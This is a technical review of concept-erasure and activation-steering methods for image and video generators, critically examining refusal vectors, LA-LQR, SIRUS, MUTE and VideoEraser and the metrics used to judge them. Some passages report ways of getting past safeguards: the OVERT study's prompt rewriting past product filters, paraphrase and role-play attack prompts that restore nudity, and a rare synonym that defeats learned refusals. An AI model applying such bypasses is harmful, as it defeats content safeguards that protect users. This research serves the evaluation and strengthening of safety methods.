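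Novello and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on the best kind of substitute for an erased concept. Closely related substitutes fit the prompt better, but the erased concept may return more easily if someone fine-tunes the model later. Distant substitutes make it harder for the concept to return, but the pictures have little to do with the prompt.

### Steering too strongly

Activation steering can break pictures even though it involves no training. In the worked example of the clothed woman, at a steering strength of 3, most of the activation no longer represented her. Steering a real network can also fail because its later layers have learned only from activations within the usual range, and that training doesn't ensure a sensible picture far outside it.

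*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested the effect of steering strength on DMD2, an image model that generates in one step. The experiment steered the model towards blurry pictures, but only prompts related to bananas were meant to be affected. With plain steering, raising the strength blurred all pictures equally. This shows that a higher strength does not limit the effect to the target. Because the test added blur on purpose, it does not establish at what strength concept removal would ruin a picture.

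Steering can be smooth within a moderate range. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) steered FLUX.1 Schnell towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, neon colours or metallic textures gradually appeared while the main content stayed in place. Adding a style is probably easier than removing a subject, and strength values are not comparable across methods. Developers therefore have to find the safe range for each model, layer and concept.

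### What should appear instead of the target?

Calling an image generic or broken implies some idea of what the model should have drawn. Most researchers compare with the base model, but Fuchi and Takagi argue that this has no good justification, partly because the base model also makes mistakes. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape, so an altered model that draws it differently is not necessarily worse.

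Researchers would prefer to compare the erased model with one trained from scratch on the same data without pictures of the target. Fan and colleagues call this retrained model the gold standard. The comparison would separate unavoidable losses from damage done by the erasure method. If a model retrained without nudity also drew bodies less well, some of that loss would come from the missing pictures.

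The standard has practical problems. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing time, and a tester would have to do it again for every target. Fuchi and Takagi add that the training data for CLIP, which supplies the text encoder, is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could retrain it. Someone would also have to find every picture of the target in the training data, which is hard. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, still drew some nudity after its developers had filtered the training data.

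A retrained model would not always give the user a sensible picture either. When Fan and colleagues retrained their small CIFAR-10 model without airplanes and then asked for an airplane, it drew unrelated images. If the retrained model is the standard, an unrelated picture can be a correct response to a prompt that contains only the target's name. Fuchi and Takagi expect something more natural, such as an ordinary tower for the Eiffel Tower or a dog for Snoopy, but they had no retrained model to check this against.

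Retraining shows what a model would generate if it had never seen the target. A developer may care more about what the user would still want without the target, which for "Snoopy in cyberpunk style" could be an ordinary dog in that style. The two standards differ on whether the image should show a dog, but collapsed output fails both. If a prompt asks for a man in front of a mirror and the model generates a brick wall, that is a failure by either standard, because pictures of mirrors, rooms and clothed men would remain in the retraining data.

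### Refusals by filters and refusal-like pictures

A blank or stock picture from an altered model differs from an explicit refusal by a product's filters, though the two can look alike. A filter may reject the prompt before generation or hide the picture afterwards, but the image model itself may still be able to draw the scene.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured how often products refuse harmless requests. They used 1,800 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request to illustrate how to destroy infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They counted a refusal when the product returned no picture or a completely masked one, and repeated the test with harmful versions of the prompts. These figures are from 2025 and describe older products:

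| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3 on the web | 51.7% | 76.3% |

The rates for harmless prompts are much higher than in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They suspect that stricter filter settings on the website explain the 33-percentage-point difference between the two DALL-E 3 results. FLUX1.1 Pro hid rejected pictures behind a black mask, so a black picture from it was not evidence of a damaged model.

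In *OVERT*, Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts to get past the filters. For prompts in the illegal activities category, the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 on the web fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A product can therefore avoid an explicit refusal and still not produce the requested scene. *OVERT* doesn't measure how often concept removal causes refusal-like pictures, because it left out fine-tuned and guided models.

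Some language models learn to refuse requests, and researchers can find a direction in their activations linked to refusing. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) computes this direction as the average activation when the model refuses minus the average when it complies. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "refusal vector" for video generators, but it refers to an ordinary steering vector that represents an unsafe concept, such as nudity, rather than a decision to refuse.

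No known study shows that a steered image model learns to refuse, as language models do. A blank picture could instead result from steering disrupting the network's activations.

The closest evidence comes from models that generate both text and images. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) fine-tuned such models to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models refused most prompts that used the word "feet" and never refused safe ones. But when a prompt called feet by the rare expression "secondary balance units", all but one of the models drew the picture every time. The models learned explicit refusal through fine-tuning, not steering, and their refusals depended largely on the wording of the request.

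## What does activation steering do to videos?

Facchiano and colleagues suppress an unsafe concept by editing a "refusal vector" out of a video model's weights. Despite the name, the vector represents the concept itself, so the edited model never declines a request. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, LA-LQR, which adjusts its correction at every layer while the model generates. In the paper's tests of both methods on the same prompts, LA-LQR removed more than half of the unsafe content, while the refusal vector removed almost none. The refusal vector changed the videos little, but LA-LQR changed them much more, apparently including many that had no unsafe content to remove.

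### Low-rank refusal vectors

Researchers usually compute a language model's refusal vector from harmful and safe prompts on unrelated subjects, according to *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, a forum post about reproducing such work. Facchiano and colleagues instead pair prompts on the same subject, such as "Naked woman bathed in warm sunlight" and the same prompt without "Naked".

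Facchiano and colleagues' method needs five pairs of safe and unsafe inputs for each category of unsafe content. Each input contains both text and an image, because Open-Sora, the main model they tested, accepts both. They subtract the safe activations from the unsafe ones, average the five differences to get a vector r, and then remove r by projection.

The nudity pairs differ in little besides nudity, but the gore pairs are less closely matched. Two of them also switch from darkness to light, including one in which a serial killer in the darkness becomes a doctor in the light, so the gore vector probably contains some darkness too. In the pairs for dangerous actions, a tiger becomes a kitten and a frozen lake becomes a pavement.

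Contrastive principal component analysis (contrastive PCA) is meant to filter out these extras. It looks for directions in which the five differences vary a lot and ordinary prompts vary little. Facchiano and colleagues use about 1,000 neutral prompts, such as "A dog runs in a park", and calculate

C = C_pairs − α C_neutral

where the two matrices on the right are covariances and α sets how much the neutral prompts count. They keep the top k directions of C and discard the part of r outside them. The remaining vector, r*, goes into the weights of the next layer:

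W_new = W_old (I − λ r* r*ᵀ / ‖r*‖²)

The new layer produces the same output as the original layer would if its input activations had no component along r*. This adds no computation during generation.

The method removed the most unsafe content when it used 100 directions (k = 100). After centring, the differences from five pairs span at most four directions, so at least 96 must come from somewhere else.

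The paper ranks the directions of C by singular value, which ignores sign. Suppose the pairs have a variance of 5 along one direction and the neutral prompts have a variance of 20 along another. At α = 1, the values in C are 5 and −20. Ranking by singular value puts the neutral direction first, which is the opposite of what the filter is for. Ranking by signed value would put the pairs' direction first, but C can have at most four positive values, so most of the 100 directions would be unrelated to the target.

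Centring causes another problem because it subtracts the average difference, which is r. The four remaining directions describe how the pairs differ from each other rather than what they have in common. The code may treat each token's activations as a separate sample, which would provide more directions, but the published equations use one difference per pair.

The final edit removes only one direction, r*, whatever the 100 directions represent. The larger subspace only affects which direction that is. For pornography, 15.1%, 13.4% and 14.7% of the videos remained unsafe at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so changing α made little difference. These tests measured removal, so they don't show that the filter protects other content.

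### How much did the refusal vector change?

Facchiano and colleagues generated 128-frame videos from harmful prompts in T2VSafetyBench, a standard safety benchmark, and GPT-4 checked sampled frames for unsafe content. In the first version of the paper, they also measured FVD between the original videos and the edited ones:

| Category | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | FVD from the original videos |
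|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 73.0% | 33.0% | 153 |
| Pornography | 44.7% | 13.4% | 144 |
| Dangerous actions | 41.8% | 9.1% | 285 |
| Gore | 74.9% | 5.3% | 220 |
| Public figures | 10.0% | 2.0% | 177 |
| Average | 48.9% | 12.6% | 196 |

The paper compares the average FVD of 196 with 947 for pure noise and concludes that the edit preserves the original context and meaning. Noise is an easy standard to beat, because a realistic video of a completely different scene would also be much closer to the originals than noise is.

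The edit probably altered many videos of public figures in which GPT-4 had found nothing to remove. Only 10% of the videos of public figures were unsafe before the edit, yet their FVD was higher than for pornography, where the edit made 31% of the videos safe. The version that Facchiano and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 also suggests this, because FVD stayed about the same on average after the edit but worsened for public figures.

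Their examples show smaller, sensible changes. Queen Elizabeth II became another person waving, a Ferrari lost its logo, and a dangerous scene gained a window frame and a railing.

On ZeroScope, an older video model, the refusal vector did much less damage than UCE, the closed-form edit designed for image models. The refusal vector cut the share of unsafe videos from 51.5% to 9.1% and raised FVD only from 60.7 to 63.5. UCE's best setting left 8.9% unsafe but raised FVD to 103. In three other settings, UCE left no unsafe videos, but the output was badly damaged, as with the collapsed image models, and FVD was between 463 and 487.

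The same test shows that another of the paper's measures, the distance between a video and a neutralised version of its prompt, can improve even when FVD is poor. UCE's best distance was 20.1, compared with 22.3 for the unedited model, at a setting where FVD was 283. On Open-Sora, the refusal vector reduced the distance by only 2% to 5%, which is weak evidence that the rest of the scene survived.

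An outside test on Open-Sora 2 found little damage. Chen and Feng applied the refusal vector to five concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style, and the average VBench quality score changed by between −0.038 and +0.008. However, they caution that the vector also erased less than other methods.

### Steering with feedback

A refusal vector makes the same edit at the same layers regardless of how the video develops. LA-LQR (Latent Activation Linear-Quadratic Regulator) instead measures how far the activation at each layer is from a chosen level and makes a correction that depends on the gap.

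Hong and colleagues treat generation as a chain of steps. Each layer turns one activation into the next, and the last layer's output determines where the next denoising step begins. A controller can add a correction u at every layer. To choose u well, it needs to predict how a change at one layer will affect the next.

That prediction is impractical for the full activations. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, the activation for a 41-frame clip contains about 88 million numbers. A table of how each number affects every number at the next layer would take more than 30 petabytes.

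Hong and colleagues therefore write 20 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts for each category and keep only the 64 directions along which the pairs differ most. Each set of directions combines 12 to 14 layers of Wan, which gives at least 240 differences, so finding 64 directions is no problem here. A matrix P converts the full activation x into 64 numbers, z = Px. For small changes, the model then behaves approximately as

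change in z at the next layer ≈ A × (change in z now) + B × correction

The method calculates A and B from one representative run and reuses them for other prompts. The evidence for doing this is a comparison of A across 20 prompts, which found that the matrices resembled each other much more than random matrices do. This is a weak test, because matrices can be far more alike than random ones and still differ enough to cause errors.

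Next comes the level to aim for. Let e be the average difference between the safe and unsafe activations in the 64-number space, and v the same vector scaled to length 1. The controller calculates

gap = λ‖e‖ − ⟨v, z⟩

correction = gap × K v

where λ sets the target level and K is a matrix that converts the gap into a change to the prompt's embeddings. Suppose that the target level is 4. A video at level 1 has a gap of 3 and gets a correction towards safety. A video at level 4 gets none. But a video at level 7, which is safer than the target, has a gap of −3, so the formula pushes it back towards the unsafe side. The rule therefore disturbs safe videos too unless they happen to be at the target level.

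To find K, Hong and colleagues minimise a total cost over the whole chain:

cost = sum of [Q × (distance from the target)² + R × (size of the correction)²] + Q_H × (final distance)²

Q penalises missing the target along the way, R penalises large corrections, and Q_H penalises missing the target at the end. If there were only one step and each unit of correction closed one unit of the gap, the best correction would be gap × Q / (Q + R). With a gap of 4, this gives 2 when Q equals R, and 3 when Q is three times R. For a long chain of layers, the calculation works backwards from the last layer and gives a smaller correction where later layers would move the activation towards the target anyway.

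LA-LQR's correction is the smallest only in how much it changes the prompt's embeddings. Its objective doesn't include the effect on the rest of the scene. It also adds the same correction to every token in the prompt, so in "a man in front of a mirror", the embedding for "mirror" shifts as much as the one for "man".

### Did safety require such large changes?

Hong and colleagues tested LA-LQR on fast versions of Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 that generate a clip in four denoising steps. They gave the models harmful prompts and had GPT-4o judge whether each video was unsafe. On Wan, LA-LQR reduced the average share of unsafe videos from 36.9% to 14.6%, while SAFREE reduced it to 26.1% and the refusal vector to 36.3%.

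The Content Alignment Preservation Score (CAPS) was introduced to measure how much of the original video survives steering. GPT-4o describes the steered and unsteered videos, and CAPS measures the similarity between the embeddings of the two descriptions. LA-LQR's average CAPS was 0.61, compared with 0.67 for SAFREE and 0.83 for the refusal vector.

The refusal vector removed almost nothing from Wan's videos, so its higher score of 0.83 doesn't show that it is more precise. The score also suggests that CAPS stays below 1 even when little has changed, probably because GPT-4o doesn't describe two similar videos in exactly the same words. Hong and colleagues don't report a score for pairs of unrelated videos, so we can't tell from a CAPS of 0.61 what share of the scene survived.

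They argue that LA-LQR's CAPS is sometimes lower because removing harmful content can require larger changes, so a low score reflects successful steering instead of damage. Their own figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose that LA-LQR changed only the videos that were unsafe before steering, and changed them so completely that each scored 0. Suppose also that the other videos scored as well as they did with the refusal vector. The average CAPS could then hardly fall below the values in the last column:

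| Category | Unsafe before | Unsafe after LA-LQR | CAPS, refusal vector | CAPS, LA-LQR | Lowest CAPS if only unsafe videos changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 71.0% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Pornography | 50.0% | 9.5% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Gore | 42.0% | 14.0% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Public figures | 10.5% | 3.0% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Dangerous actions | 10.9% | 7.3% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

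For copyright and pornography, LA-LQR's score is well above this limit, so the changes could have been needed for safety. For the other three categories, the score is below the limit, so LA-LQR must also have changed videos that GPT-4o had already judged safe. This is clearest for public figures, where GPT-4o had judged about nine in ten videos safe, yet average CAPS fell to 0.66. For dangerous actions, the margins of error imply a sample of 55 videos, so LA-LQR reduced the number of unsafe videos only from six to four.

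One weakness of the test is that GPT-4o may have counted a video as safe because it failed to recognise the public figure, in which case changing the face was appropriate. The reported spread of CAPS for public figures, 0.673, is also implausibly large and may be an error. On HunyuanVideo, LA-LQR's scores are all above the corresponding limits, so the test doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues there. But the limits are very generous, because even a drastically altered video would rarely score 0.

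LA-LQR compares more favourably with SAFREE, removing much more unsafe content in two categories while changing the videos by a similar amount. For copyright, both methods had a CAPS of 0.67, but LA-LQR left 37% of the videos unsafe and SAFREE left 51.5%. For pornography, LA-LQR had a slightly lower CAPS (0.59 compared with 0.62) but left 9.5% of the videos unsafe, compared with 36.5% for SAFREE.

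Gore is the exception, with a CAPS of 0.41 for LA-LQR and 0.69 for SAFREE. The prompt pairs are a likely reason. For pornography, the safe prompt only drops the word "naked", but for gore it often removes the person too. One pair replaces a corpse slumped against a wall with an abandoned backpack, and another replaces dead soldiers on a battlefield with empty armour. The resulting direction therefore leads away from bodies as well as blood. LA-LQR can reach its target level precisely and still remove the person, because the target partly represents the absence of a person.

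The violence pairs for HunyuanVideo change even more. In one, a mass shooting in a cinema becomes friends laughing at a comedy. In another, a killer holding a bloody knife becomes a painter holding a brush. LA-LQR's CAPS for violence was 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the refusal vector. Closer pairs might preserve more of the scene, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

The refusal vector may not have been tested fairly on Wan, where its poor result is hard to reconcile with the large reduction on Open-Sora. Hong and colleagues say they had to keep its strength low because higher settings often produced severe visual artefacts, but they don't report how removal and damage changed with strength. The best layers to edit may also differ between the two models.

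The main and appendix tables for Wan differ on which subject-consistency score belongs to the refusal vector and which to a third method, which uses a language model to choose the words to steer. If the main table reverses these two labels throughout, the refusal vector left 31.9% of the videos unsafe, with a CAPS of 0.79. LA-LQR would still have removed far more unsafe content than the refusal vector and changed the videos more.

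### Does motion survive?

On Wan, LA-LQR raised average subject consistency from 0.964 to 0.971. Most of the increase came from gore, where the score rose from 0.946 to 0.974 and CAPS was lowest. Hong and colleagues take such scores as a sign of good video quality, but losing the person from the video could itself have raised the score.

Lost movement could have raised it too. Fan and colleagues warn that simple erasure methods can freeze motion in video models, or let the target return in later frames. The appendix to Hong and colleagues' paper reports dynamic degree, the share of clips with strong movement, which helps to check for freezing:

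| Model and category | Clips with strong movement before | After LA-LQR | Subject consistency before | After LA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, gore | 80% | 74% | 0.946 | 0.974 |
| Wan, public figures | 81% | 85% | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| HunyuanVideo, animal abuse | 96% | 59% | 0.951 | 0.975 |
| HunyuanVideo, violence | 95% | 96% | 0.942 | 0.971 |
| HunyuanVideo, sexual content | 72% | 97% | 0.966 | 0.967 |

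The number of moving clips fell most for animal abuse, from 26 out of 27 to 16. Subject consistency rose at the same time, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only that score. Some of the lost movement was presumably the abuse itself, such as a man kicking a dog. The safe prompts for this category also favour quiet scenes, such as someone brushing a calm horse. The count of moving clips doesn't distinguish the removal of a kick from the loss of harmless movement.

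LA-LQR did not make videos static in general. Averaged across categories, dynamic degree rose from 80% to 82% on Wan and fell from 91% to 90% on HunyuanVideo. The HunyuanVideo average fell only slightly, despite the drop for animal abuse, because movement increased in clips with sexual content. For violence, consistency rose without any loss of strong movement.

Dynamic degree can stay about the same even when very different things are moving. For example, a shooting could become a cheerful crowd without affecting the score. The clips were also short. Those from HunyuanVideo had 41 frames at 16 frames per second, or about two and a half seconds, which leaves little time for a person's appearance to drift or a removed object to return.

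### When does steering corrupt a video?

Facchiano and colleagues found that a low steering strength (λ) left much of the unsafe concept in place, while a very high one visibly corrupted the frames. They chose λ = 1 as the best compromise. They show the corruption in example frames but don't measure quality at each strength, so the strength at which harmless content starts to degrade is unknown.

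Hong and colleagues also saw severe artefacts in Wan's videos when they increased the strength of the refusal vector. A strength that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another, or too low to have much effect.

Side effects also depend on which layers are edited. Open-Sora has 19 blocks that process text and video separately before combining them in attention, and Facchiano and colleagues edited only the last three. Starting the edit three blocks earlier removed about as much unsafe content but made the videos flicker and their colours drift. Editing even earlier blocks lowered quality further. Flicker and colour drift damage temporal coherence, and a judge that checks single frames for nudity or blood could miss both. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) treats matching concepts to layers as the central issue for erasure in video models.

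LA-LQR can steer the prompt's embeddings, the video's tokens, or both. Hong and colleagues compared these options by making videos redder, a change that is easy to see. Steering the embeddings was enough to add red. Steering the video tokens also worked, but tended to overshoot and cause more artefacts. Steering both had a stronger effect, but also caused artefacts at high strengths. They therefore steered only the embeddings in their safety tests.

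This comparison rests on a few example videos made with very different strength settings. The text steering examples use Q values from 1 to 3, while the video token examples use values from 10 to 10,000. Adding a colour is also a different task from removing a person's nudity. The examples support starting with the text, but they don't show how much more damage video steering does at the same level of removal.

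*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a separate reason for caution about editing the video side. It tested interventions in different parts of Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX to find where these models represent movements. Intervening in the attention layers that bring in the text allowed selective removal of a movement. Changing the temporal positional encoding, which marks where each token belongs in time, cannot target one action because the encoding supports movement throughout the video.

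Steering video tokens is not always harmful, however. Cheng and colleagues improved the quality of videos from a smaller version of Wan 2.1 by adjusting one dimension of the activations, whose peak was 59 times the average. Steering a randomly chosen dimension had almost no effect or made the videos slightly worse. Steering worked better on tokens at certain boundaries in the video than on tokens elsewhere, and it worked best early in denoising, when the overall structure forms. These tests don't show that steering the same dimension could remove a concept safely.

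*EraseSAE* (Wang et al., 2026) tries to make video steering more selective with a sparse autoencoder that tracks where and when each feature appears. The paper reports an SSIM 8.3% higher than that of the strongest competing method, along with better erasure.

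## Do other video erasure methods keep motion and continuity?

Steering is one of several ways to remove a concept from videos, and every method has to avoid faults that a single picture cannot have. An object may flicker, or a person's face or clothes may change partway through the clip. The removed concept may be absent from the opening frames but return later. Movement may freeze, so that a prompt for a dancer produces a woman standing still.

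According to Fan and colleagues, a target removed from the first frame can return in a later one through the layers that pass information between frames. They also criticise two methods made for video, saying that VideoEraser tends to produce near-static clips in which the requested action never happens and that T2VUnlearning often loses the main subject. Tests by other groups support the criticism of T2VUnlearning, but the evidence on VideoEraser is mixed.

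### SIRUS, a method that tries to spare the rest of the clip

In July 2026, Chen and Feng published a method called SIRUS and a set of tests that score removal separately from damage to the rest of the clip.

SIRUS leaves the model's weights alone. To describe the target, it puts the target's various names into template sentences and collects the embeddings of those names. The main directions among these embeddings form a subspace. When a user enters a prompt, SIRUS looks for exact matches to the names, then for tokens whose embeddings lie close to the subspace. If it finds no strong evidence, it may pick out a few weaker candidates. It then edits only the flagged tokens:

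new embedding = e − α × (part of e in the subspace)

This resembles SAFREE's projection. The model may still draw the target from habit, however, so SIRUS also makes a correction at each denoising step. It runs the network on a reference description of the target and calculates

residual = prediction for the target − prediction for the edited prompt

final prediction = guided prediction − η × w × residual

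where η sets the strength and w changes over the course of generation.

SIRUS limits the damage in two ways. It caps the residual at a set multiple of the prompt's effect, which is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. If the multiple is 0.5 and the prompt's effect has a length of 4, a residual of length 6 shrinks to 2. SIRUS also averages the residual over successive steps to avoid sudden jumps.

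The weight w falls from 1 to 0, so the last steps, which determine texture and other fine detail, run without the correction. But SIRUS acts most strongly in the early steps, when the scene's layout forms and the correction could rearrange it most.

### Frame-level and video-level tests

Chen and Feng sample 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and use a classifier to check each frame for the target. The frame-level score is the share of all sampled frames that show the target. At the video level, a clip fails if the target appears in four or more of its sampled frames.

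The two scores can differ greatly. If a method leaves the target in four frames of every 16-frame clip, 25% of frames show it and no clip passes. If another method leaves a quarter of the clips unchanged and removes the target from the rest, 25% of frames still show it, but 75% of clips pass.

The threshold of four frames is lenient, because a clip with nudity in three frames counts as a success. The published percentages are consistent with 50 clips per concept. If there were 50, then 40 of SIRUS's nudity clips passed, but five of those still contained nudity in one to three frames. For churches, 24 clips passed, and 11 of those still showed a church in one to three frames. A stricter threshold would catch these clips, but it would also fail clips in which the classifier wrongly flagged a single frame.

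Chen and Feng tested five targets on CogVideoX: nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. On average, 70.4% of SIRUS's clips passed, compared with 44.4% of VideoEraser's. The target remained in 25.7% of SIRUS's frames and 47.2% of VideoEraser's. SIRUS did best on Van Gogh's style (94%) and worst on churches (48%) and parachutes (50%). Chen and Feng attribute the difficulty with parachutes to the canopy, which is large and stays in view throughout the clip. Their results table omits the unaltered model, so some clips may have passed because that model would not have produced the target either.

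These tests measure only removal, so the table also gives Chen and Feng's count of frames that keep their person. They repeated the count with attack prompts, which use paraphrases or role play to bring the nudity back. The last two columns are VBench scores for the ordinary nudity prompts:

| Method on CogVideoX | Clips that pass | Person still there | Person still there, attack prompts | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
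|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| SIRUS | 80% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| VideoEraser | 52% | 73.7% | 79.7% | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| SAFREE | 52% | 75.2% | 25.7% | 0.931 | 0.986 |
| T2VUnlearning | 88% | 33.4% | 9.5% | 0.880 | 0.963 |

T2VUnlearning would rank first if methods were scored only by a nudity detector, but the person was missing from two thirds of its frames. On the attack prompts, 98% of its clips passed the detector, though the person appeared in fewer than one frame in ten.

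SAFREE's side effects depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It kept the person in 75% of frames on ordinary prompts but only 26% on attack prompts, where 86% of its clips passed. A developer who checked for people only on ordinary prompts would miss this drop.

A CLIP-based measure barely reflected the loss of people. Chen and Feng removed the target words from each prompt and scored how well the clips matched the remaining words before and after the intervention. On the attack prompts, the ratio of the two scores for T2VUnlearning was 0.979, where 1 means no change, even though nearly all the people had disappeared from the clips.

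SIRUS lost the person in about a fifth of frames, and some of this loss seems to come from removing more nudity. When Chen and Feng left out the correction based on the reference description, the person remained in 87.9% of frames, but only 42% of clips passed. The edit to the prompt's embeddings raised the pass rate without losing the person more often. Without that edit, the pass rate fell to 62% and the person remained in slightly fewer frames (75.4%).

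The person count doesn't show whether the person is the same one, in the same pose or doing what the prompt asked, so a clip in which a dancer turned into a different person sitting down would still get a full score.

SIRUS barely changed the continuity scores on CogVideoX. Averaged over the five targets, subject consistency rose from 0.962 to 0.964 and motion smoothness fell from 0.988 to 0.986. Most of the quality loss was in how individual frames looked. On the newer model Wan 2.2, both continuity scores fell for all five targets, though usually slightly. The largest drop in subject consistency was for parachutes, from 0.964 to 0.941.

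Chen and Feng do not report how much movement the clips contained. VBench gives a frozen clip almost perfect scores for consistency and smoothness, so SIRUS's results don't rule out lost movement. VideoEraser's scores are more informative because its average subject consistency fell to 0.941 and its smoothness to 0.979, whereas widespread freezing should have raised both. These drops don't fit Fan and colleagues' description well, though the averages could hide some frozen clips.

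The comparison has other weaknesses. Chen and Feng developed the winning method themselves, and they did not test prompts unrelated to the target.

### Removing a movement instead of an object

A developer might want to remove an action such as kicking or stabbing while keeping the person who would have performed it. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* presents MUTE, a method for doing this that is based on the paper's experiments with Wan 2.1.

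In one experiment, researchers set the verb's embeddings to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers. They scored the videos with X-CLIP, a model that matches videos with text and gives a higher score when the movement is present. The score fell by 1.53 for pushing, 1.07 for biting and 0.72 for kicking, but rose by 0.10 for punching. Cross-attention therefore carries information about particular movements, though the rest of the prompt may be enough to suggest some of them.

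Another experiment scaled the temporal positional encoding to zero, which gives all frames the same position in time. The clips became nearly static, losing camera and background motion along with the target movement. The researchers judged this by eye, which should be enough for an effect this large.

Changing the weights of the cross-attention layers worked less well. After 1,000 steps of ESD training, the loss had fallen by about 97% for each of six movements, but the average movement score had fallen by only 0.23. One possible reason is that classifier-free guidance amplifies what training leaves behind. If training removes 80% of the difference that "kicks" makes to the prediction, a guidance scale of 6 increases the remaining 20% to 1.2 times the original difference.

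MUTE therefore corrects the prediction at every step, just before guidance. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with the verb's embedding replaced by the average embedding of the whole prompt sequence. The difference is the movement's direction:

d = prediction with the verb − prediction without the verb

MUTE then builds a mask from the size of d at each position in the clip, and subtracts

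correction = α × M × d, where M = ‖d‖ / max ‖d‖

The mask M is 1 where the verb has the most effect and close to 0 where it has little, such as on a distant wall. In the examples the researchers examined, the peak was more than 20 times the average, so a typical position had a mask value below 0.05.

The default strength is α = 5. Where M is 0.2, this removes exactly the difference the verb made. Where M is 1, it removes five times that difference, which pushes the prediction well past the version without the verb. The researchers justify a high α by saying that other words in the prompt also convey some of the movement. But a high α can overshoot, like a projection with λ above 1.

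The tests covered 20 violent or forceful movements, with up to three prompts each. On Wan 2.1, MUTE lowered the movement score by an average of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, 0.50 for T2VUnlearning, 0.33 for ESD and 0.09 for UCE. MUTE beat VideoEraser on 14 of the 20 movements but made choking slightly more recognisable. On CogVideoX, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and it rose for six movements, including shooting.

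In the best examples, MUTE removes the movement and preserves most of the scene. A man who was kicking a door now stands calmly in front of it, in the same room and clothes. Someone who was stamping on a cardboard box now bends over it, and the box stays intact. On average, though, MUTE changed the clips a great deal. On Wan, the average SSIM between its clips and the base model's was 0.31, where 1 means identical. Removing a movement always causes some change, and the paper gives no SSIM for the competing methods.

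A test on five movements raises doubts about how specific MUTE is. When the researchers replaced MUTE's direction d with a random direction of the same size, the movement score still fell by 1.19, versus 1.84 for MUTE. The random direction also changed the pictures less, with an SSIM of 0.51 versus 0.31. Much of the fall in the movement score could therefore come from disturbing the clip in general. Removing the mask hardly affected the scores, but the researchers say it prevents background faults, which they saw when inspecting the clips.

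Seventeen volunteers each compared 20 pairs of clips and generally preferred MUTE to VideoEraser. For visual quality, MUTE received 82.4% of the votes and VideoEraser 7.6%, and the rest were ties. MUTE also won on suppressing the movement, by 57.9% to 12.1%. Some of VideoEraser's clips had clear continuity faults. In one, the shoe on a kicking foot vanished over several frames and left a bare foot. In another, an extra hand appeared on a cardboard box. The volunteers judged how realistic and natural the clips looked, but they did not judge how much of the original scene remained.

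**Other actions.** The paper reports no scores for movements that should survive. If a prompt doesn't contain the listed verb, MUTE does nothing, so a prompt for a man running gives exactly the same clip as before. A prompt with two actions is harder, such as a man who kicks a ball while his friend waves. The paper's only evidence that MUTE can remove one movement and keep others is a set of examples in which people still make small movements and the camera keeps its path. Because MUTE depends on the verb, a paraphrase of "kicks" could also bring the movement back.

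### VideoEraser

Like SIRUS, VideoEraser modifies the prompt's embeddings and the predicted noise, but with the opposite timing. Its correction starts near zero and grows, which Xu and colleagues chose to preserve the early composition. In Chen and Feng's tests, this did not clearly preserve more of the clip. The average LPIPS distance from the base model's frames was 0.675 for VideoEraser and 0.643 for SIRUS (lower means less change). For nudity, VideoEraser did slightly better, at 0.586 to SIRUS's 0.595.

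To keep frames consistent, VideoEraser calculates a single strength for the whole clip at each step:

strength = w₀ × (step / total steps) × average gap over all frames

The gap is the difference between the predictions for the user's prompt and for the target. Averaging it gives neighbouring frames the same correction strength. If each frame had its own, the correction could be strong in one frame and weak in the next, which might cause flicker. Xu and colleagues illustrate smoother transitions with example frames but report no continuity score.

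Oddly, the formula also makes the correction grow as the prompt becomes less like the target, and switches it off only when the average gap exceeds 1. Since 1 is about the typical size of the noise, the correction probably stays on for most harmless prompts.

This may help explain VideoEraser's effect on other subjects. Xu and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time from AnimateDiff, a video model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Recognition of the target fell from 77.4% to 3.5%, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 71.8% to 60.1%. When they erased celebrities, recognition of the other celebrities fell from 63.3% to 48.3%.

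Editing the prompt can do even more damage. Like SAFREE, VideoEraser finds the tokens to edit by leaving out one at a time, and it uses a threshold of 1%. When Xu and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.1% while erasing garbage trucks, recognition of other objects dropped from 58.7% to 18.3%. Recognition of the trucks hardly changed, from 3.9% to 3.5%.

### T2VUnlearning and EraseAnything++

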